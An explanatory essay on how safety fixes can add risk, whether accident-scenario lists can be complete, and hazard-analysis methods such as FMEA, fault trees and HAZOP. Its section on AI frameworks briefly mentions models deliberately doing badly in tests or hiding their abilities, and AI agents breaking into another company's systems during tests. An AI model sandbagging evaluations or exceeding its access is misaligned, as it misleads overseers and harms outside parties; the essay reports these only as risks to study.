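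The door had replaced some of the risk posed by people outside the cockpit with risk posed by people inside it. This danger was already known by then, because in November 2013 the captain of a LAM Mozambique airliner had locked out his co-pilot and crashed the plane in Namibia, killing 33 people.

These crashes don't prove that stronger doors do net harm. When a door deters a hijacker, there is no accident report, so the lives lost are much easier to count than the lives saved. The comparison also depends on how many hijackers and suicidal pilots there are, and nobody can measure either number well.

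The response to Germanwings raised the same difficulty. Europe's aviation regulator recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant had to go in whenever a pilot came out. In 2016 the regulator let airlines decide whether to do this after assessing the risks themselves, and in 2017 German airlines dropped the rule, arguing that it created new risks.

### Whether safer cars make drivers careless

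In the late 1960s American regulators began to require seat belts, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety equipment in new cars. Engineering studies implied that without these devices there would have been 20 per cent more road deaths. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers who felt safer took more risks, which offset virtually the whole benefit.

In his figures over time, deaths inside cars appeared to fall while pedestrian deaths and non-fatal crashes appeared to rise, as one would expect if protected drivers became less careful. His comparison between states didn't show this pattern, however, and many other things that affect road deaths also changed over those years.

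Suppose 100 people die on the roads each year, 80 in cars and 20 on foot, and a new seat belt halves the chance that a crash kills someone in the car. If drivers respond by driving less carefully and have 20 per cent more crashes of every kind, deaths in cars fall to 80 × 0.5 × 1.2 = 48 and pedestrian deaths rise to 24, so the total drops from 100 to 72. Drivers would need to have about 67 per cent more crashes to bring the total back to 100, and about 33 of those killed would then be pedestrians, up from 20.

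Later studies mostly contradict the claim that people completely offset safety measures by taking more risks. Alma Cohen and Liran Einav (2003) studied American seat-belt laws and found that wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the regulator had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belted drivers became more careless. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) did find more reckless driving as NASCAR's racing cars became safer, but racing drivers, unlike ordinary commuters, earn their living by taking such risks. People may well take more risks in response to some safeguards, but there is little reason to assume that this cancels out the benefit of most safeguards.

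### Backups that conceal faults

Engineers often protect a system by adding a second part that does the same job as the first. Marais and Leveson, in *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, describe how this went wrong at an American Air Force installation. An operator could open a relief valve if the pressure got too high, and engineers had added a second valve in case the first one failed. When the operator sent the command to open the first valve, its indicator lights came on, but the valve stayed shut. Because of the lights, the operator saw no need to open the second valve, and the system exploded.

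The lights showed only that power had reached the valve. According to Marais and Leveson, the engineers had been so confident in the backup that they saw no need to examine the wiring. The second valve could have prevented the explosion only if the operator had known the first was closed.

The political scientist Scott Sagan argued more broadly, in a 2004 article on guarding nuclear sites, that redundancy does not automatically improve safety. Backups can share a weakness, people can neglect a duty because they expect someone else to do it, and managers can use the extra protection as a reason to take more risk. Hiring more guards also raises the chance that at least one is a thief's accomplice. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one (an invented figure), the chance that a team includes at least one accomplice is 1 per cent for ten guards and 9.5 per cent for 100.

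A larger team also stops more outsiders, and an accomplice has more colleagues to evade, so Sagan's argument doesn't set a general limit on the number of guards. But it shows why analysts can't calculate the benefit of adding a guard by multiplying failure probabilities as if guards were identical, independent machines.

### Human checks in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm what to do. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks early on "out of an abundance of caution", and they had worked in smaller outages.

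Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but this time they sent so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

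Success in smaller outages was poor evidence about a large one, because this sort of limit can go unnoticed until demand exceeds it. Suppose 20 assistants each answer two questions a minute, or 40 between them. At 35 questions a minute, cars hardly wait. At 60, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are waiting and the newest will wait 15 minutes. These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has per car.

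Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some of the stalled robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to move particular cars first. That is difficult if remote assistance handles each car separately. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent software failure in the cars. In his essay on edge cases, he urges companies to plan their staffing for such surges and to prepare for earthquakes and hurricanes before one happens.

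Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should shorten the queue, but it may also remove some checks that would have caught a mistake. Waymo does not say how often a remote worker's answer changed what a car did, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection the company is giving up.

### Fixes that feed the problem

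Some side effects of a fix take months or years to appear. Marais and Leveson describe them with system dynamics, a method that represents an organisation as a set of feedback loops. In a balancing loop, a problem prompts a response that reduces it, while in a reinforcing loop, a change leads to more of the same change. A fix can start both, and if the reinforcing loop is slower, managers see the improvement before the side effects.

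In one example, a plant's equipment keeps breaking down. Managers blame poor maintenance, write more detailed procedures and supervise the workers more closely. Workers may make fewer mistakes at first. But skilled workers resent the supervision and leave, while others follow the procedures even where they are wrong. Breakdowns increase again, so the managers write still more procedures.

Punishment can have a similar effect by cutting off information. Marais and Leveson write that near-collision reports tripled when the FAA gave pilots immunity for reporting, then fell to a sixth of that level when it withdrew immunity. On those figures, pilots ended up filing about half as many reports as they had before immunity. A manager who saw only the falling count might have thought flying was getting safer.

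In another of their patterns, a fix relieves a symptom but leaves its cause in place. If poor maintenance causes an aircraft's rudder to fail, the airline may improve its rudder procedures without reducing the pressure on mechanics to work faster. Once the rudder problem disappears, the airline feels much less urgency to deal with that pressure, which may later cause a different part to fail.

These patterns help analysts decide what to watch after a change. Analysts can't use them to predict whether a particular fix will backfire, because the diagrams show the direction of each influence but not its strength. For example, a detailed procedure may drive some workers away but prevent a hundred errors for each one who leaves.

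### When a correction adds a new error

In software, *fault reinjection* occurs when correcting one error introduces another. *The Fly-Fix-Fly Antipattern for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* gives this as the reason for restarting the mileage count after every fix.

Suppose a car has driven three million miles without a dangerous failure. By the 3/n rule, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. Engineers then change the braking software, and the new version drives 30,000 miles without a failure. Those miles alone support only a rate below one in 10,000 miles. Adding the old miles would give a much lower limit, but only by assuming that the change introduced no new fault, which is what the test was meant to establish.

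Engineers can analyse which parts of the system the change could have affected, and they can also rerun earlier tests on the new version. Rerunning tests catches a new error only if an old test triggers it, and tests written before the change may not run the new code. Evidence that the first version of MCAS was harmless was little reason to think the later version was safe, because the later version needed only one sensor and moved the tail four times as far.

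Retraining a machine-learning system makes the analysis even harder because it may slightly change the system's response to every situation, whereas a programmer who edits code can often point to the lines that changed.

### Counting what a fix adds

To find out whether a fix is worthwhile, analysts have to subtract the risk it removes from the risk it adds. If it lowers the rate of a scenario from r to r′, and each occurrence causes damage x, then

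change in risk = Σ rⱼ·xⱼ − (r − r′)·x

where the sum covers every new path j to a loss, with its own rate and damage.

Suppose a machine has an accident scenario that occurs 10 times per million hours. A fix reduces this to once per million hours but adds 20 new paths to an accident, each of which also occurs once per million hours. The total rises from 10 to 21 accidents per million hours, so if all the accidents are equally bad, the fix makes the machine more dangerous.

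The increase would be easy to miss. Engineers who tracked only the original scenario would see a 90 per cent reduction. The other accidents would look unrelated, and each new path would be ten times rarer than the original scenario was before the fix. If reviewers ignored anything that happened less than twice per million hours, they would dismiss all 20 new paths.

The severity of the new accidents can reverse the result. If each did a tenth as much damage as the original, the 20 paths would add the equivalent of 2 accidents, and the fix would be well worth making. If each did ten times as much damage, a single new path would outweigh the fix's whole benefit.

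The number 20 is also an assumption, and a simple filter on a gauge would probably add far fewer. Fixes that connect previously separate parts, or that can take control away from a person, deserve more suspicion because they can go wrong in more ways.

### How often fixes do net harm

We can't estimate how often fixes create new hazards from famous cases such as Fermi 1 and the 737 MAX. These cases are famous because the fixes went wrong, and fixes that work don't prompt inquiries. Ten well-known harmful fixes could have come from 100 fixes or from 100,000.

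Overall results are better evidence. Airlines have made many changes after accidents, and the risk to passengers fell nearly 40-fold over about half a century. Other improvements contributed to that fall, but it would be hard to explain if most of the changes had done more harm than good. Some fixes could still have added more risk than they removed, because total risk falls as long as fixes reduce it on average.

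To estimate how often a fix does net harm, researchers would need a register that lists each change before its outcome is known. For each change, it would record the scenario the engineers wanted to prevent, the hours of operation before and after, and losses of every kind, including those that seemed unrelated. Researchers would also need data on similar systems without the change, because accident rates vary for other reasons. A company could provide some of this comparison data by updating half its fleet first.

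Even then, because the accidents are rare, researchers would need about two million operating hours with the fix and two million without it to have about a four in five chance of detecting the rise from 10 to 21 accidents per million hours. Each group would need roughly 230 machines running day and night for a year. This would be feasible for a company with hundreds of identical machines but not for the owners of a single experimental reactor.

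Engineers have to rely on reviewing a change before they make it. Lochbaum argues that the Fermi meltdown was avoidable if reviewers had asked what would happen if a plate broke loose. That question takes little effort to ask and applies to almost any added part. But reviewers could have asked many other questions, and it is much easier to see which one mattered after the accident. A review can catch only the side effects that someone thinks of, so it depends on the same skill as the original safety analysis, which is listing what could go wrong.

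## Whether a list of accident scenarios can be complete

A list of accident scenarios could be called complete if it contains every scenario that leads to a loss, or if it contains just those responsible for nearly all the risk. Nobody can list every scenario for a system that is open to the outside world. Covering nearly all the risk may be possible, but it is hard to show that a list does so.

Analysts can list every scenario only if they define the problem narrowly. Suppose the solvent tank has three valves, each either open or shut. An engineer could check all eight combinations in an afternoon. That list would be complete for valve positions, but it would leave out a leaking valve, a lorry backing into the pipes and a delivery of the wrong solvent.

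The share of scenarios that a list includes can be very different from the share of the risk it covers. In the example, the tank's analysts found three of the four scenarios (75 per cent), but those three account for only €7,500 of the €17,500 expected loss (43 per cent). Adding fifty trivial scenarios would make the list much longer but hardly change the share of the risk it covers.

In a real plant nobody knows the €17,500. Analysts could instead wait for accidents and count how many were on the list beforehand. If all of the next 20 were, up to about 15 per cent of accidents could still come from unlisted scenarios, by the 3/n rule. Analysts would need about 300 accidents, all on the list, to show that it covers 99 per cent. An industry with many small accidents could collect that many, but nuclear power has had only a handful of meltdowns. Neither the count nor the methods for estimating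 unseen scenarios from data account for severity, and one unlisted accident could do more harm than 299 listed ones.

### Lists for the open road

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes how the car industry applies ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles. Engineers identify hazards, assess each one, and reduce its risk until no single hazard is unreasonably dangerous. The standard does not explicitly require them to add up the risks, so a car could pass with many small hazards that are dangerous in combination, like the tank's 500 rare spills. UL 4600, a newer standard for driverless cars, strongly recommends adding up the risks.

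ISO 21448, which covers cars that cause harm without malfunctioning, also addresses scenarios missing from the list. Developers are supposed to keep searching and testing until the remaining unknown dangers pose no unreasonable risk, which would make the list complete in the sense of covering the risk. Koopman and Widen point out that the standard presumes developers can get close enough to this kind of completeness before they release the car.

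Developers limit what the list has to cover by defining the conditions in which the car is meant to drive, such as certain streets in certain weather. This works only if the car stays within those conditions. A pilot can decide not to take off in a storm, but a driverless car has to detect when conditions change and respond safely. In San Francisco, one robotaxi drove into a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete.

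How much a list covers also depends on how broadly analysts word each entry. In one of Koopman and Widen's cases, another vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then lost track of her and pulled over, dragging her underneath. The company tried to portray this as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. The exact sequence was unusual, but an analyst could have covered it without imagining it, by listing "the car hits someone and then moves while their location is unknown".

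### The large pipe and the small leak

Nuclear regulators long relied on a short list of severe accidents, called *design-basis accidents*. A plant's designers had to show that it could withstand each one without endangering the public. The best-known example was a sudden, complete break in the largest pipe carrying cooling water to the reactor. Designers also had to assume that some of the safety equipment would fail at the same time. It seemed reasonable to assume that a plant that could withstand this could also withstand a smaller leak.

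The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, whose critics Kaplan and Garrick answered, covered a much wider range of accidents. A group led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and reported in September 1978. The group considered the study's methods sound, but could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low, and thought it had greatly understated their uncertainty.

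The Lewis group also distinguished the two senses of completeness. It held that analysts could never list every accident sequence, and that the important question was whether they could show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. Any calculation of the risk would therefore remain open to doubt and revision.

The Lewis group also complained that the NRC had made too little use of the study's findings. According to the study, small leaks, human errors and ordinary disturbances such as a pump stopping contributed much of the risk. The group found that the NRC gave these too little priority in both its research and its regulation.

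Six months later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened as intended but then stuck open. A control-room light, misleading like those at the Air Force installation that exploded, showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours.

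The emergency pumps started automatically and could have kept the reactor core covered. But the leak was at the top of the system, which made the water level there rise even as the reactor lost water. The operators had been trained not to overfill the system, so they cut the emergency flow. About half of the core melted, though little radiation escaped.

The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, chaired by John Kemeny, explained why preparing for the large break had not been enough. A large break develops so fast that machines have to respond. A small leak can take hours, and the outcome may depend on what people do in that time. A small leak could therefore be harder for operators to handle, even though a large break was worse for the equipment, and the industry had spent far less effort on training and instructions than on equipment.

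The scenario was also on record. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut the emergency flow. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that made both reactors warned colleagues that the same event at full power could damage the fuel, but no new instructions reached Three Mile Island in time. The Kemeny commission concluded from the Reactor Safety Study's figures that such an accident should have been expected within the more than 400 years of operation that American reactors had accumulated. A longer list would have helped little, because the people who could have acted on the existing one were preparing for other accidents.

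### The wave at Fukushima

The first four reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, stood about 10 metres above sea level. When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) obtained the plant's first licence in the 1960s, it assumed a maximum tsunami of about 3 metres, based on a wave from Chile in 1960. It raised the figure to 5.7 metres in 2002 and 6.1 metres in 2009. On 11 March 2011, a tsunami of about 14 metres flooded the site and disabled most of the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down. Many of the generators were in basements, where a single wave could reach them all.

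TEPCO had calculated that such a wave was possible. In 2002 a Japanese government panel of earthquake experts said that a major tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off the coast, including near Fukushima. TEPCO's engineers applied this assumption to the plant in 2008 and calculated a wave of up to 15.7 metres. Managers doubted the assumption and asked a committee of civil engineers to study it. TEPCO did not build defences in the meantime, and gave the regulator the 2008 calculation only four days before the disaster.

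TEPCO's managers had some reason to doubt the 15.7-metre wave estimate. It assumed a large earthquake where none was on record, and other models gave lower waves. But the managers could have acted without settling the question, by making the generator rooms watertight or putting a generator on higher ground, for much less than the cost of a sea wall.

TEPCO and some nuclear experts afterwards treated the tsunami as a "black swan", an event they could not have expected. *Thinking the unthinkable* (Krausmann and Necci, 2021) rejects this view, citing the Japanese parliament's investigators, who called the accident man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Under the definitions used here, the tsunami was a foreseen scenario.

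### The scenario gap in chemical plants

The European Union's Seveso III Directive requires chemical companies that handle large amounts of dangerous substances to assess their major accident risks. Lindhout and colleagues report a "significant gap" between the scenarios these companies foresee and the major accidents that happen.

Lindhout and colleagues do not put a percentage on the gap. As evidence for it, they cite a 2003 analysis by Kleindorfer and colleagues of American plants' accident histories and worst-case scenarios, and a 2016 article by van Dort about a method for choosing safeguards. *Unknown Risk* (Lindhout, 2019), a shorter version of the argument, cites only the American analysis. Comparing real accidents with worst-case scenarios is bound to show a large gap, because few accidents are as bad as the worst case. Lindhout and colleagues see this as part of the problem, because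 a company that lets one extreme scenario represent a whole group can overlook the smaller and likelier ones, as the nuclear industry did when it used a large pipe break in this way.

Lindhout and Reniers (2017) give more direct evidence in *Risk validation by the regulator in Seveso companies*. Lindhout inspected Dutch chemical plants for 13 years, and his written account of that work is the source of the 44 hazard types that he and his colleagues later placed in Gowland's matrix. In the 2017 study, he and Reniers marked possible reasons why each type had escaped control. They marked 25 types as "unknown", but gave 24 of these another possible reason as well, such as a flawed method or too little effort. For 20 of the 44, one possible reason was that somebody had chosen not to look.

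These figures rest on one inspector's experience and the authors' judgement, but they suggest that companies could identify much of what they call unknown risk with a more determined search.

An inspector cannot easily make a company carry out that search. Lindhout could check whether a company had followed a recognised method and challenge particular figures. When he looked deeper, he ran into specialised chemistry, equipment designed by other firms and huge numbers of incomplete documents. Eventually he could say only that he saw no shortcomings, which is much weaker than saying the list was complete. He also describes trade associations that prepared standard risk assessments for all their members to save on consultants. Such assessments are likely to miss anything specific to one plant.

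Lindhout and colleagues think the gap explains much of why the rate of major accidents in the Netherlands and Belgium stopped falling decades ago. That is plausible, but the rate would also have stopped falling if companies had neglected dangers already on their lists. Lindhout saw this neglect too, including known dangers that nobody had yet dealt with.

### Dismissed scenarios and unimagined ones

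Krausmann and Necci study industrial accidents set off by natural hazards. In each case, information was available that could have warned the operator, though operators often describe such accidents as unforeseeable.

| Accident | How the operator had prepared | What others knew or had recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Romania, 2000: rain and melting snow broke a dam at a gold mine, spilling about 100,000 cubic metres of cyanide waste | It had no way to release excess water in an emergency | Such weather was unusual but had happened before |
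| Czech Republic, 2002: a flood lifted chlorine tanks and tore off safety valves, releasing over 80 tonnes | It had prepared for a 100-year flood, but the water rose 1.3 metres higher | Historical records described similar floods |
| Texas, 2017: a hurricane flooded a plant and cut the power for refrigeration, and unstable chemicals caught fire | It did not consider it credible that a flood would disable power and cooling | Its insurer had warned it, and the area had flooded in 1994 and 2015 |

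The Czech plant had flooding on its list and had built defences against it. But each year there is a 1 per cent chance of a flood at least as large as the 100-year flood, so the chance of at least one in 40 years is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent. Anyone who marked flooding as covered would have missed most of the remaining danger.

Krausmann and Necci also cite two reviews of accidents in the chemical industry. Baybutt judged all 68 incidents he reviewed predictable and preventable, and Bridges found no black swan among 50. Both men knew how the accidents had happened, which makes any accident look more predictable. An accident can also result from breaking a well-known safety rule even though the plant's analysts never wrote down that sequence of events. The reviews are therefore good evidence that accidents nobody could have imagined are rare in this industry, but they don't show how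 many of the 118 were on a list beforehand.

Some accidents surprise everyone. In 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected about 6 megatons because they believed that the more common of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. It reacted too, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew later died. A more thorough meeting would probably not have found this scenario, because the designers had the physics wrong.

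When analysts dismiss a scenario, it helps to record why and what evidence would change their minds. In 2002, TEPCO's managers could have recorded that they were assuming no large earthquakes would occur off Fukushima. The 2008 calculation would then have shown them how high the wave could be if that assumption was wrong. Such a record can't help with a scenario that no one foresaw, as at Castle Bravo. Only a general precaution, such as a much wider evacuation zone, would have protected people there.

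### When the analysis itself may be wrong

Analysts sometimes conclude that a catastrophe has a probability of one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that readers should not accept such a figure without question, because it holds only if the argument behind it is sound.

Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters is

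P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|¬A)·P(¬A)

where ¬A means that the argument is flawed. Suppose the report's figure is one in a billion, the chance of a flaw is one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001001

This total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the analysts refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total would still be one in a million.

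They could make more progress with a second argument that does not depend on the first. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. With the other numbers unchanged, the risk falls to about two in a billion. But two teams may rely on the same data or textbook. If a tenth of the flaws in one argument also affected the other, the risk would be about one in ten million, fifty times as high.

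Ord and colleagues support the one-in-a-thousand figure with data on error rates in science and medicine. One study estimated that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. In hospitals, about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses are wrong, even though a mistake could kill the patient. The comparisons are loose because several teams may check an important safety study, and many flawed papers are never retracted.

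The chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed is even harder to estimate, and it affects the result just as much. If that chance were one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total would be only two in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to know these values accurately, so their formula is more useful for showing that a tiny probability is unsupported than for calculating the right one.

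Ord and colleagues argue that when a report gives a risk of one in a billion, a flaw is more likely to mean that the true risk is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. For ordinary probabilities, they accept that the true risk could just as easily be lower. Correcting for possible flaws also matters only when the stakes are enormous. An extra one in a million chance of a billion deaths adds 1,000 expected deaths, but the same extra chance of a house fire would not justify rewriting a report.

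The main example is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, which some people feared would create a black hole that could destroy the Earth. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, and argues that this estimate is far more likely to be wrong than the disaster is to happen. Physicists also have evidence that does not depend on a theory of black holes, which is a much better reason for confidence than Mangano's estimate. Cosmic rays, some with more energy than the collider can produce, have been striking the Earth and other bodies for billions of years.

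Ord and colleagues divide possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Castle Bravo's designers had an inadequate theory of how lithium behaves. The solvent tank's analysts were right that pressure rises with depth, and their arithmetic was correct, but they assumed in their model that the liquid would never change. A missing scenario is usually a flaw in the model, so estimating the probabilities of the listed scenarios more carefully will not correct it.

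### Short lists in AI safety

Companies that develop advanced AI systems publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what safeguards they add if they find any. In July 2025, the European Union published a voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The code and the two companies' frameworks each name only a few dangers.

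| Document | Dangers it names |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version of April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks; AI that improves itself |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version of February 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; AI in a position to commit serious sabotage; automated research and development |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation |

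The EU code also requires developers to look for other large-scale risks from each of their most advanced models, whether to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. They must consider incidents and near misses involving similar models, and write scenarios for every risk they identify. OpenAI also considers a wider range of risks when it decides what belongs in its framework. It has a second list of dangers it is still researching, including models that deliberately do badly in tests. But its formal thresholds apply only to the three dangers in the table.

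A short list has practical advantages. A company can define a threshold for each danger, design a test and decide in advance what to do if a model crosses the threshold. Outside experts can repeat the test, and a regulator can check whether the company kept its promise. A duty to look for other risks is much harder to enforce, because a company could meet it with a long document that nobody acts on. An official reading it would be in the same position as Lindhout at the chemical plants. Specialists in biological weapons are also scarce, and a company that spreads them over fifty dangers may test none of those dangers well.

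The main objection is that a danger can be serious but hard to test. Under its framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without AI, and either sudden or irreversible. A slow loss of people's ability to make their own decisions would probably not qualify, however much harm it did. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and left it to its other policies, while the EU code lists harmful manipulation as one of its four dangers. A company's researchers are also likely to work on whatever its framework measures, as the NRC's researchers did with large pipe breaks.

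A short list can look more complete than it is because a single entry can cover very different scenarios. "Cyberattacks", for example, includes a criminal who asks a model for help. It also includes an AI agent that breaks into another company's systems during a test, as happened at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. A developer can stop the criminal by training the model to refuse or by closing the account, but neither measure helps when the developer itself is running the agent and no criminal is involved.

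The argument about flawed analyses also applies to the tests. If a model fails every test of whether it could help build a weapon, the developer can conclude that the risk is low only if the tests were sound. They were not sound if the model hid its abilities or if the testers didn't give it the tools a real attacker would use. A claim of extremely low risk therefore needs more support than test results, such as evidence that the safeguards would work even if the model could help build a weapon.

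The EU code could eventually provide evidence on whether an open search finds anything useful. Developers have to give the EU's AI Office their list of risks for each model, and later report serious incidents. Officials could count how many of those incidents the developer had listed beforehand, and how many of the listed ones only the open search had identified. They would have to decide in advance how closely an entry must match an incident, since "cyberattacks" could otherwise match almost anything an AI agent does to a computer.

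## Methods for finding hazards systematically

Without a systematic method, the results of a search for "other risks" depend on who attends the meeting and what occurs to them that day. Since the 1940s, safety engineers have developed several procedures, each of which turns something the analysts already have, such as a parts list or a description of the plan, into a series of questions to work through.

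People still have to supply the answers, and the procedures differ in how much they rely on the analysts' imagination. Suppose several teams each use a different procedure to analyse the solvent tank before the purchasing department switches to the lighter solvent. They all know that the shut-off and the operator both rely on a pressure gauge. A team will find the lighter-solvent scenario only if something prompts it to ask about a different liquid.

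### Working forward from broken parts

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), analysts start from a list of the system's parts. For each part they write down the ways it could fail, called failure modes, and trace what each failure would do to the rest of the system. They also note how anyone would find out. The American military published a procedure of this kind in 1949. Part of the table for the tank might look like this:

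| Part | Failure mode | Effect | How someone would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauge | Sticks at 60 per cent | The pump keeps running, the screen misleads the operator and the tank overflows | The reading stops changing |
| Gauge | Reads too high | The pump stops early | The tank holds less than expected |
| Shut-off | Jams | The pump keeps running unless the operator stops it | The reading passes 95 per cent |
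| Screen | Freezes | The operator cannot see the level, but the shut-off still works | The clock on the screen stops |
| Pump | Does not start | The tank stays empty | Nothing flows |

Many companies then score each row from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, and multiply the three scores. A stuck gauge with scores of 9, 3 and 8 would get 216, and a frozen screen with 4, 3 and 2 would get 24, so the engineers would deal with the gauge first. The product only ranks the rows. It is not a probability, and 216 does not mean nine times the risk of 24.

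An FMEA works through a parts list, so the analysts can stop when they have dealt with every failure mode they wrote down for every part. They still need imagination to think of the failure modes and to follow the effects far enough. They also normally consider one failure at a time. The jammed shut-off becomes dangerous only if the operator also reacts late, and the table shows this only because somebody added "unless the operator stops it".

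The hazard from the lighter solvent is hard to find by starting from a parts list, because no part fails and the gauge measures the pressure correctly. An analyst could find it by adding "reads too low" as a failure mode and then asking what, apart from a defect in the gauge, could cause a low reading. But nothing in the parts list prompts the team to think about the liquid, unless they count the solvent as a part.

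### Working backward and forward through trees

A *fault tree* starts from the accident. Analysts write one unwanted event at the top and ask what could directly cause it, then ask the same about each cause. They join the causes with AND if all must happen and with OR if any one is enough. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile.

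For the tank, the top event is an overflow during filling. It happens if both of these are true:

- The shut-off does not stop the pump, because it has jammed OR because the gauge has stuck.
- The operator does not stop the pump, because of a late reaction OR because the operator trusts a stuck reading.

The analysts then look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the overflow. In one of the two sets here, the shut-off jams and the operator reacts too late. In the other, the gauge sticks and the operator does not notice that the reading has frozen. The stuck gauge disables the shut-off by itself, so the only other event needed is the operator's failure to notice.

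With probabilities, the tree gives a number. Suppose the shut-off jams during a filling once in ten years, and the operator then reacts too late one time in ten. Suppose also that the gauge sticks with a probability of 0.0022 a year, and that the operator misses it half the time, because a reading of 60 per cent looks reassuring. Then

P(overflow) ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.0022 × 0.5 = 0.01 + 0.0011 = 0.0111 per year

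or about one overflow in 90 years. These invented figures reproduce the probabilities in the analysts' original table of three scenarios. An analyst who forgot that the operator depends on the same gauge might use one in ten for the operator in both places. The stuck gauge would then contribute only 0.00022, a fifth of the right value.

An *event tree* runs in the other direction. It starts from an initiating event, and at each later point the tree splits according to whether a safeguard works or a condition holds. Here it starts with the stuck gauge:

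| Does the operator notice? | Does the spill catch fire? | Outcome | Probability per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (1 in 2) | No spill to catch fire | Nothing lost | 0.0011 |
| No (1 in 2) | No (10 in 11) | Large spill | 0.001 |
| No (1 in 2) | Yes (1 in 11) | Large spill and fire | 0.0001 |

Analysts can combine the two trees, using an event tree to lay out the sequences and a fault tree to work out how likely each safeguard is to fail. Engineers call this combination *probabilistic risk assessment*, and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied it to nuclear plants.

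Analysts find the candidate causes in a fault tree by repeatedly asking "what could cause this?" They stop when they reach events for which they have data, or which they see no point in dividing further. The branches of an event tree end at a safe state or a loss, but analysts must first choose the initiating events, and there is no rule for deciding when that list is long enough.

Either tree could include the lighter solvent. If the team had written "the gauge reads too low" instead of "the gauge sticks", the next question would be why, and one answer is that the liquid is lighter than the one the gauge was set for. But a team that has found a familiar cause for an event can easily move on to the next event without looking for other causes.

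The operator's one-in-two figure is a different kind of number from a gauge's failure rate. The *STPA Handbook* argues that such probabilities apply only to things that fail at random, which software and people do not. An operator who misses a frozen reading usually has a reason, such as a phone call or a long history of false alarms, and that reason may last all night.

### Departures from the plan

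A *hazard and operability study* (HAZOP) starts from what the designers intended to happen. The method comes from the British company Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), which was planning a plant to make phenol in 1963. Three people spent four months going through the design, meeting on three days of each week. They first asked what the designers could have done instead, and later asked how the process could depart from the design.

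The team divides the plant into sections called nodes and states the intention for each. For the line that fills the tank, it might be "Pump the specified solvent from the lorry into the tank, and stop at 95 per cent." The team then combines properties such as flow, level and composition with a fixed set of guide words, commonly "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". For every combination that makes sense, the team looks for causes and consequences, decides whether the existing safeguards are good enough, and records any action to take.

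| Guide word and property | Possible cause | Possible consequence |
|---|---|---|
| No flow | Someone left a valve shut | The pump overheats |
| More level | The shut-off jams or the gauge sticks | The tank overflows |
| Less flow | A hose is partly blocked | The lorry blocks the yard for hours |
| Reverse flow | The pump stops with the valve open | Solvent runs back and spills at the lorry |
| As well as solvent | Rainwater gets into the lorry | Water collects at the bottom of the tank |
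| Other than the specified solvent | A supplier delivers a different liquid, or somebody orders one | The gauge reads wrongly and the tank overflows |

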